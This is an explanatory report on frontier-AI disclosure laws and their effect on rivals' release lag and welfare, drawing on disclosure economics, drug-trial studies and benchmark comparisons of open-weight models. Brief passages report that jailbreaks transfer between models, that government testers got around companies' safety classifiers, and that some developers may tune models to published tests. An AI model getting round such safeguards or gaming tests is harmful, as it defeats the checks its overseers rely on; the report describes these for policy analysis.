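# Mandated disclosure of AI safety and capability evidence: its effects on competitors' lag and on welfare

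## What developers must disclose and what counts as a competitor's lag

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to reveal evidence, either to the public or only to an authority. Drug makers have had such duties for decades. In the past few years, legislators in Europe and several American states have extended them to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The laws aim to let officials, researchers and the public judge how dangerous a model is and how well its developer controls it. Competitors can also read the published documents, so a disclosure law may change how soon they bring out a comparable model. It is not obvious whether the law would speed up or delay that release, or whether society would gain.

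The incumbent is the developer that has a system first and must by law disclose its evidence. An entrant is a new firm or established rival that releases a comparable system later. The lag is the time between the two releases.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published detailed benchmark results for a model called Mythos before releasing it and disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities. A rival laboratory that read those results learned that a model with such skills could exist and could compare the scores with its own, but it did not learn how to train such a model. Anthropic also revealed that Mythos had made its own staff about four times as productive on average. That figure may matter more than any test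 score to a rival deciding how much to spend on automating its own research. The publication alone does not show whether any rival moved faster as a result.

### Capability evidence and safety evidence

Capability evidence consists of test results that show what a model can do. Safety evidence consists of findings about a model's dangers, the safeguards against them and how well those safeguards work. An entrant can use capability evidence to learn what is achievable, and safety evidence to save work later, when it must find out whether its own model is fit to release.

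A test for dangerous capabilities usually produces evidence about both safety and capability. If a developer tests whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a high score is a warning and also proof of skill in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. A competitor who reads such a result learns something about the model's abilities, even if the developer did not mean to reveal them. A description of the added safeguards, and of attempts to break them, is almost entirely safety evidence.

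Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Charnock and colleagues worry that details of how a developer divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that a visible shift of computing towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own research. They mostly propose giving the public a high-level summary, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the sensitive details to regulators and outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Confidential reporting gives competitors no direct access to the information, but an authority can still pass on some of what it learns through anonymised statistics or the rules it writes later.

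### What the laws require as of December 2026

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them and applies safeguards in response. It must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

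The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The act does not require developers to publish their ordinary scores in coding or mathematics, their training methods or their data. California therefore requires developers to disclose only the capability evidence that bears on catastrophic risk, and a summary of that evidence is enough.

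The publication duty also depends on deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it. During that time, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law, but competitors may eventually see anonymised and aggregated information about incidents in an annual report, which the Office must start producing in January 2027.

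A developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer makes the first judgement about what counts as a trade secret, and the publication rules do not require an official to approve redactions beforehand. Redaction therefore limits what an entrant can learn from a mandated document, and the incumbent has considerable influence over that limit.

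California's legislators expected transparency to help competition and listed this among its benefits in the act's findings. Their wording is close to that of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had commissioned. The report's summary mentions better-informed decisions by consumers, the public and policymakers. Rivals catching up faster could also increase competition, but that is less clearly welcome if they do so by cutting corners.

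New York's law starts on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's thresholds, framework, transparency report and redaction rule almost word for word. Confidential reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation. This clause could matter more over time than the other details, because New York could widen what competitors get to read without passing another statute.

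Illinois's law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an annual independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this as its main step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a statement of identity and ownership with the state from January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

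The state also gets a redacted copy, because the developer makes its redactions before sending the report to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency (DLA Piper, 2026). The informed outsider in the audit is therefore a private firm that the developer pays, although the act bars other financial ties between them and forbids tying the fee to the result. Illinois also requires the summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, to help others verify claims about models. This format also makes it easier for a competitor to compare developers' results.

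New York and Illinois fine developers at most $1 million for a first violation and at most $3 million for a later one. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless treats the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in these states and across the country.

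The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on the few whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission offers a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with both sets of duties. Signatories commit to keep records on their models and to give relevant information to firms that want to build those models into their own products. The American laws do not single out these firms as an audience for disclosure, and some of them may train models themselves.

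For systemic-risk models, signatories follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that they write a framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it, and give the Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The framework has to include the developer's estimates of when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier it has reached so far, which would greatly interest a competitor. Article 78 of the act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Measure 10.2 of the Code commits signatories to publish summaries of the framework and the model report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information.

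The EU duties took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. None of the three American states requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, although proposals in the US Congress would.

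### The four parts of the lag

An entrant that starts from the incumbent's success must learn what is possible, build a comparable model, produce safety evidence and, where the law requires it, pass a review by a regulator or certifier. The approval lag is the time the last two steps take. The months below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Part of the lag | Months (invented) | How disclosure could change it |
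|---|---|---|
| Learning what is possible | 1 | Published results shorten it; an entrant that holds back to see more results lengthens it |
| Building | 4 | Copying shortens it, and so does extra spending by an entrant that now feels behind |
| Producing safety evidence | 3 | Reusing the incumbent's tests shortens it; a hurried entrant may also skip tests |
| Review | 2 | Reliance on earlier evidence shortens it; a reviewer who has seen better evidence may demand more |

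The lag here is 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 months, of which the approval lag is five. Published capability evidence can save this entrant at most one month by showing what is possible. If the same evidence alarms its managers into doubling the research budget, the saving comes out of the four months of building and could exceed one month. Reliance, the use of an earlier applicant's evidence or a rule built on it in place of one's own evidence, can shorten only the last five months. Current American state laws require no approval review, so the lag under them would be eight months.

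Real developers overlap these jobs, so adding up the time each one takes overstates the lag. If this entrant tests early versions during the last two months of building, its lag falls from ten months to eight. Using borrowed tests to cut testing from three months to one then saves only one month, because the reviewer cannot start until the model is finished.

It also matters whether the lag is counted from publication or from release. Suppose the incumbent publishes its results two months before release, as a developer may under all of these laws, and the entrant starts work that day. The entrant still needs ten months, but it arrives only eight months after the incumbent. The lag can also shrink when disclosure doesn't help the competitor at all. Suppose an established rival will release its model on December 1 regardless, and writing up the danger tests delays the incumbent's release from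 February 1 to March 1. The lag drops from ten months to nine, but the rival's model arrives no sooner and users wait a month longer for the incumbent's. A claim that disclosure shortens the lag therefore needs to be supported by both release dates.

Any measured gap between developers also depends on what "comparable" means. An entrant may match the incumbent at writing code long before its safeguards are as strong.

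### Welfare, spillovers and how to read a model

A shorter lag is desirable only if it increases welfare, which is the total benefit to users, firms and everyone else, minus costs and the expected harm from accidents. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. In another invented example, a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident counts as a $20 million loss, even in years without an accident. An entrant that arrives three months early but raises that chance to 5 percent adds $30 million of expected harm, which the benefit to users must outweigh.

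A spillover is a benefit that one firm's work gives another without payment. If the incumbent publishes a test that exposes a weak safeguard, the entrant can run it without having to invent it, and society saves the cost of inventing it twice. The incumbent may also lose profit because competitors learn from what it discloses, a loss known as a proprietary cost. Some of that loss may be a transfer rather than a loss to society. When competition lowers the price by $10, that $10 moves from the incumbent to the customer. Welfare changes only if the lower price brings in customers who would otherwise have gone without, or if the lower profit discourages further research and testing.

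Much of the reasoning about disclosure and rivalry uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, what each can do, what each gains from every outcome, and what each knows. Private information is what one player knows and another does not, such as an unpublished test result. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice, given what it knows and what it expects the others to do.

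The same disclosure law can speed up or slow down an entrant, depending on how likely the entrant already thinks a technique is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the incumbent has tried a new training technique and knows whether it worked, while the entrant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it did. Trying the technique would cost the entrant 4 and bring in 10 if it works, or nothing if it fails. Without disclosure, the entrant's expected return is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so it doesn't try the technique. If the incumbent must publish its result, the entrant goes ahead whenever the incumbent reports success. Disclosure therefore speeds up the entrant in three cases out of ten and changes nothing in the other seven. If the entrant instead thinks the chance is 50 percent, its expected return is 5, so it would go ahead without disclosure. Publication then changes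 its decision only in the half of cases where the incumbent reports failure, by stopping it from trying the technique.

A full model would also let the incumbent respond. If publishing a success leads a competitor to follow, the incumbent may test less, release later or redact more, and the entrant will take that into account. The modeller compares release dates and welfare in equilibrium with and without the duty. The results depend on the model's assumptions. Many disclosure models assume that whatever a firm publishes is true, and the state laws give that some support because all three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The laws don't support assuming that the incumbent publishes everything it knows, since each lets it withhold trade secrets.

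## What firms reveal without a mandate, and what a mandate does to testing

A disclosure law changes what competitors know only if the incumbent would otherwise have withheld some evidence, so its effect on the lag depends on what firms publish voluntarily. A well-known argument in the economics of information implies that they would publish everything, in which case entrants would learn nothing new from the mandated disclosures.

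### The unravelling argument and its premises

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. The argument needs five premises. The firm has evidence about its product's quality, and buyers know this. The firm can withhold the evidence but cannot falsify it. Showing the evidence costs nothing. The firm earns more when buyers think more highly of the product. Buyers draw sensible conclusions when the firm stays silent.

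Suppose that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. Any firm with quality above 0.5 would earn more by disclosing its evidence, so it does. The firms still silent have quality between 0 and 0.5, so buyers will pay them only 0.25, and every firm above 0.25 now gains by disclosing too. This repeats until only a firm with quality 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so in equilibrium buyers assume that a silent firm has the lowest possible quality.

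Few real markets look like this. Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, dropped the premise that disclosure is free. Suppose that publishing costs every firm the same amount of profit, a proprietary cost of c. A firm with quality q then earns q − c if it discloses. If all firms below some cut-off t stay silent, their average quality is t/2, and buyers pay them that. A firm exactly at the cut-off must earn the same either way:

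t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, firms disclose only if their quality is above 0.4, so two in five stay silent. The silent firms' average quality is 0.2, so a firm at 0.4 earns 0.2 whether it publishes (0.4 − 0.2) or stays silent. Buyers still expect lower quality from a silent firm, but they no longer assume it has the lowest possible quality. If c is 0.5 or higher, no firm discloses.

A mandate changes nothing for the 60 percent of firms that already publish. It makes the other 40 percent pay the disclosure cost of 0.2, an average of 0.08 per firm across the market. The loss to society depends on how much of that 0.08 competitors gain. Under the mandate, buyers also stop paying 0.2 for products worth 0.05 or 0.35.

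This version assumes that publishing costs every firm the same, so a mandate brings out only mediocre results, which an entrant would hardly want to copy. But a breakthrough probably gives competitors more to work with than a failure does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's result is equally likely to be weak (worth 0.1), good (worth 0.6) or a breakthrough (worth 0.9). Publishing costs 0.05 if the result is weak or good, but 0.85 if it is a breakthrough, since a competitor would soon match it. The developer with the breakthrough would keep only 0.05 by publishing, so it stays silent, as does the developer with the weak result. Buyers pay a silent firm 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9. The developer with the good result publishes, because 0.55 beats 0.5. A mandate would now bring out both the weak result and the breakthrough, which is the result an entrant most wants to see.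 The right to redact trade secrets lowers the 0.85 cost by letting the developer publish a finding but withhold the method.

Unravelling also fails when buyers don't know whether the firm has any evidence. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that buyers cannot tell a firm that never tested its product from one that tested it and disliked the result. Firms with bad results can then hide among the untested. Take the market with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, make disclosure free again, and suppose half the firms have no evidence. The silent group consists of that half, with average quality 0.5, and the tested firms below the cut-off, with average quality t/2. A firm at the cut-off is indifferent when

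t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t),

which gives t ≈ 0.41. About two in five of the tested firms keep quiet even though publishing would cost them nothing. An outsider who finds no result for a biological weapons test in a developer's documents has the same difficulty, because the developer may have skipped the test or may have run it and said nothing.

### Drug firms facing a newly approved competitor

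The best measurements of how competition affects disclosure come from drug trials. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, studied middle- and late-stage trials that began between 2007 and 2019 and were listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. She matched each trial to the diseases it covered, producing 147,413 trial-disease pairs. Sponsors posted results on the registry within two years of finishing the trial in only about 30 percent of these pairs.

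Sponsors in crowded markets posted less, but crowded markets may differ in other ways. Kao therefore studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a competing drug under priority review, a status for drugs it considers likely to be a significant improvement. These reviews take 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74 days, so other firms cannot easily predict the approval date. Kao compared private firms' trials in diseases where such an approval had occurred with trials in diseases where it had not yet occurred. The approval lowered the chance that a firm reported within two years by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 41 percent, a fall of about 13 percent. Reporting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the approval, which makes it more likely that the approval caused the fall. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and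 Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025), reports the same 13 percent fall.

Kao found no sign that trials became less likely to advance to the next stage after a competitor's approval, so the fall in reporting doesn't seem to come from firms running worse trials under competition and having less worth reporting. Reporting also fell by similar amounts for drugs that advanced and for drugs whose development stopped. That fits poorly with a fixed proprietary cost, which would mainly deter firms with poor results from reporting, and better with a cost that rises with the value of the finding. Patents also seem to contribute, since publishing a result before filing can help a competitor challenge the patent later. In the more crowded diseases, results came out about 23 months later relative to the patent filing. Protecting patents may matter less to AI developers, who protect their training methods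 largely by keeping them secret.

Kao's firms were already subject to a mandate, a 2007 law that required most sponsors to post results within a year of finishing a trial and set fines of up to $10,000 a day. But the FDA did not publicly threaten anyone with that fine until April 2021. When UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* summarised the study, the agency had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines. An Oxford team's tracker put the fines it could have imposed at $37.43 billion or more. Even full enforcement might not have changed much for the largest drugs. Kao calculates that withholding results for a year would cost $3.65 million in fines, while AbbVie's Humira had revenue of $20.7 billion in 2021.

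The firms in the study could treat a legal duty as optional, and they did so more when a competitor arrived. The maximum fines in New York and Illinois are also small next to a frontier developer's revenue. But only a handful of frontier developers exist, and each launches a few major models a year, so anyone can notice a missing transparency report, whereas a missing trial result is one among thousands. A thin report is harder to notice than a missing one, so an AI developer under pressure would probably publish a thin report rather than none.

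Heavier penalties for withholding information may not lead firms to disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they catch him withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. One possible explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the state doesn't compensate buyers, so the result may not apply to the AI laws.

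### What AI companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The scoring was finished before California's law took effect, so the Index mostly records what companies disclosed when no American law required it. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that drop may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies, but some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

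Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but say too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill, so a published score may overstate what the model can do. Unravelling requires evidence that buyers can verify, and they cannot verify much of this evidence.

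Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. Proprietary cost is a natural explanation for the secrecy about data and computing, which would help an entrant build a comparable model. The risk of lawsuits also gives developers good reason to say little about their data, regardless of competitors. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Some companies may also have been silent because nobody had asked. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Since a request was enough to get that information, they presumably didn't think it was worth much to a competitor.

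A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments can ask questions and read the answers. Few consumers choose a chatbot by studying its documentation, so a company that sells to them loses little by disclosing less. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little to gain from ranking very high.

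The risk summaries that the American state laws require are close to what most leading companies already publish in some form, and the laws don't require the details of data that companies guard most closely. If the Index is a fair guide, a mandate gives an entrant less new information to help it catch up than one might expect from reading the statutes. Its larger effect may be to stop developers from doing what the drug firms did, which was to publish less as competition grew.

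### Whether a mandate discourages testing

The main objection to disclosure mandates is that a firm that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to test. The discussion so far doesn't account for this, because it takes the evidence as given.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 14 or 6 to buyers, and a test costing 1 reveals which. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests gets either 14 or 6, which averages 10, or 9 after paying for the test. A firm that doesn't test has nothing to disclose. Buyers understand this, expect an average product and pay 10, so the firm does not test.

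If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can test in secret and announce only a good result. If buyers still paid 10 for a silent firm's product, a firm that tested would sell for 14 after a good result and 10 after a bad one, earning (14 + 10)/2 − 1 = 11 on average. That is more than the 10 it would earn without testing, so every firm tests. Buyers come to realise that a silent firm has probably seen a bad result, and once every firm tests, silence is worth only 6. Testing then yields (14 + 6)/2 − 1 = 9, against 6 for a firm that skips the test. Firms therefore keep testing, although each would have been better off, at 10, if none could. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a similar result in a more general model. A seller would like to commit to gathering no evidence, but it gathers some anyway if it can do so secretly and cheaply enough, and the buyer benefits.

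In this example every bad result is revealed because buyers know that every firm tests. Suppose instead that half the firms cannot run the test at any reasonable price. The silent group then consists of those firms, whose products are worth 10 on average, and half as many tested firms, whose products are worth 6. Buyers pay (2 × 10 + 6)/3 ≈ 8.67. They overpay for the bad products by 2.67 and underpay for the untested products by 1.33 on average. A mandate would correct both prices, but it would also end the testing.

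Polinsky and Shavell analyse this trade-off more generally. Let h be the harm that buyers can expect from a product, π(h) the firm's profit when buyers know h, and E the average over all possible values of h. Under a mandate, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm. This is more than zero, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price, so in their model a mandate weakens the incentive to test without removing it. With voluntary disclosure, let s be the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. The firm discloses only if h is below s, and the value of the test is

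∫₀ˢ [π(h) − π(s)] f(h) dh,

where f(h) is the probability density of h. In words, the firm gains π(h) − π(s) whenever the news is good and loses nothing when it is bad. The equilibrium value of s is a weighted average. If u is the share of silent firms that never tested, then s = u × E[h] + (1 − u) × E[h given h ≥ s].

Testing is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under a mandate. A bad result does less damage if the firm can hide it, and a firm that skips the test earns less because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result (s > E[h]). So more firms test, and the public hears more good news. Under a mandate, fewer firms test, but buyers learn every result and judge untested products correctly. Polinsky and Shavell show that welfare can be higher under either rule, and they found no simple condition that determines which is better.

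More testing can leave society worse off. In the example with values of 14 and 6, the test only tells buyers which product they have, so if they would buy either one, society spends 1 and gains nothing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information and that a mandate is desirable for sellers. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, also finds too much investment in many situations if the party doing the testing has all the bargaining power. A firm in that position keeps the whole benefit of good news, while Polinsky and Shavell's firms have to share it with their customers. When demand is linear, a test under a mandate is worth exactly half as much to a firm that shares the benefit as it could be worth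 to society. If the social value is $2 million, the firm gains $1 million and will skip a test that costs $1.2 million.

A test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities may be more useful than one that only sorts good products from bad. Suppose the product worth 6 also does 4 of damage to people who never bought it, and the developer could prevent that damage at no cost if it knew. The test then saves 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average and costs 1, so it is worth doing for society. But a firm under a mandate still skips it, because the prices buyers will pay haven't changed. Polinsky and Shavell's model doesn't cover this case, because all the harm in it falls on buyers. It also leaves out competitors by assuming that each firm makes a different product, so that one firm's disclosure has no effect on another. With a competitor in the model, a firm might test less to avoid helping the competitor, or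 test more in the hope that a strong result would make the competitor back off.

The objection also assumes that the firm knows no more than its buyers before it tests. But AI developers watch their models for months during training and often have a good idea of how a test will turn out. If the developers that expect bad results are the ones that skip the test, buyers have reason to be suspicious of any developer that skips it. Polinsky and Shavell note in a footnote that when firms have prior information, consumers can infer from a decision not to test that the expected harm is above average. Unravelling then begins at the decision to test rather than the decision to disclose, but only if outsiders know which tests a careful developer would have run.

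Liability for accidents also changes the effect of a mandate. If firms must compensate every victim regardless of fault, buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model no longer care about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. If firms pay only when they have been careless, the original trade-off remains. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, add a regulator that must approve the product. They find that a firm that is not fully liable may then test too little or too much. An AI developer cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so its liability for the worst accidents would always be incomplete.

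### Requiring the tests as well

A law can require firms to run the tests as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, compulsory disclosure would be desirable, because it could no longer reduce testing. But they question whether regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

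Drug regulation suggests that required tests can stay rigorous when firms face competition. A firm that wants the FDA to approve a drug has to run trials, whatever it fears they will show. Kao found that a competitor's approval made firms only 1.6 percent less likely to randomise their trials (assign patients to treatments by chance). She thinks the effect is so small partly because regulators expect good design. A competitor's approval also cut the reporting of results by 13 percent, so competition reduced what drug firms published far more than it lowered the quality of their tests. This finding applies to AI only where somebody can refuse approval, which the American states currently cannot do.

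The AI laws require testing only in part. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the developer cannot quietly drop a test it has promised. But the developer decides what to promise, and the statute lists no tests. The developer can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification. Polinsky and Shavell's objection that mandatory disclosure discourages testing applies most to the duty to report to California's emergency office on risks from internal use, because a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to report. The framework must address internal use, which limits such cuts but does not rule them out. Auditors in Illinois will be able to check whether a developer did what it promised.

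The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and document the work. A provider therefore cannot lawfully avoid a bad result by not testing, although it still has considerable say in which tests it runs. Because most of the details stay confidential, a bad result also does the provider less commercial harm than it would if it were public.

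## What an entrant can copy from published evidence

Copying from published documents saves an entrant time only when it replaces work the entrant would otherwise have to do. For most entrants, the hardest work is building the model, and the documents that disclosure laws require contain little about how to build one.

### What each kind of content saves

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They save an entrant the most, because a company that has them can run the model immediately and adapt it. No disclosure law now in force requires developers to publish their weights. Some developers, including several Chinese companies, choose to publish them, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

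Training details, including the model's architecture, its data and the order of the training steps, rank next. An entrant that knows them can skip many failed experiments, but it still has to train the model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes three months, during which the incumbent moves further ahead. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would hardly need to if they could learn all the training details from competitors.

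Even an outline of a method can help an entrant a lot. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned roughly how it worked but not its exact architecture or training techniques. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, had several imitators within months, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. These entrants knew that the approach worked and could guess at the method. An entrant can learn that much from a safety report, but also from a product launch.

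The test method ranks below training details and covers the tasks, the scoring rules, and the tools and computing budget given to the model. Copying a method mostly shortens the work of producing safety evidence, but it can also help with building a model, because a developer can train its model to do well on a published test. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than others, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. If so, an entrant's published scores catch up faster than its abilities.

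A description of safeguards saves work only for an entrant that wants safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. Z.ai had not matched American safeguards, whatever it had read about them. Reports of specific weaknesses may be easier to reuse. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too, so every other developer can use one developer's report of a jailbreak to test its own models.

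A score published on its own is the least useful evidence for an entrant to copy. Like the Mythos results, it shows only that a level of performance is possible, though it may change how hard the entrant decides to compete.

### Sorting the contents of real reports

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a government document, but it covers much of the same ground as a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Most of its 21 pages present scores, including results for GLM-5.2 and four competing models on nine capability tests. A competitor could use the test methods in the appendices to repeat the public tests, but not PortBench, a software test whose tasks CAISI keeps private. The pages on safeguards report how often the safeguards failed but not how Z.ai built them, and no section covers training.

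The report includes one small detail that a competitor could try in an afternoon. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt format supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Z.ai had already published the format, so the report did not reveal anything new by including it.

Developers' own documents sometimes reveal a little more. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. They also cite Anthropic's statement that it used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. They consider general statements like these a safe way to inform the public, but worry that more detailed accounts could show competitors a new use for AI, or where in the training process a company relies on it. An entrant learns even from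 the general statements that using AI this way is worth trying, but not which tools and permissions the agents had or how often they went wrong.

The same companies also exchanged information in confidence with a few outsiders, and an entrant would have learned more from it than from a system card. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read internal documents for its review of the company's report on sabotage risks. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

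The risk assessments and safeguards that California requires large developers to summarise belong in the lower half of the ranking. They could help an entrant test its model and might help it design safeguards, but they would do little to shorten the months it spends building the model.

### How far the followers trail

No one has measured how much reading a disclosure speeds up an entrant. Several organisations have measured how far other models lag behind the leading ones, mostly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

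Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is generous, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the scores. If its estimated score must be higher than the earlier model's, the gap grows to six months.

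CAISI borrows a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the test results. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the leading American model in the comparison, had roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The gap looked more like two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of those tests were private.

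*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in cyber skills alone. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier, but in a 32-step attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the most recent measurement, from October 2026.

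| Measured by | Follower | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
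| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

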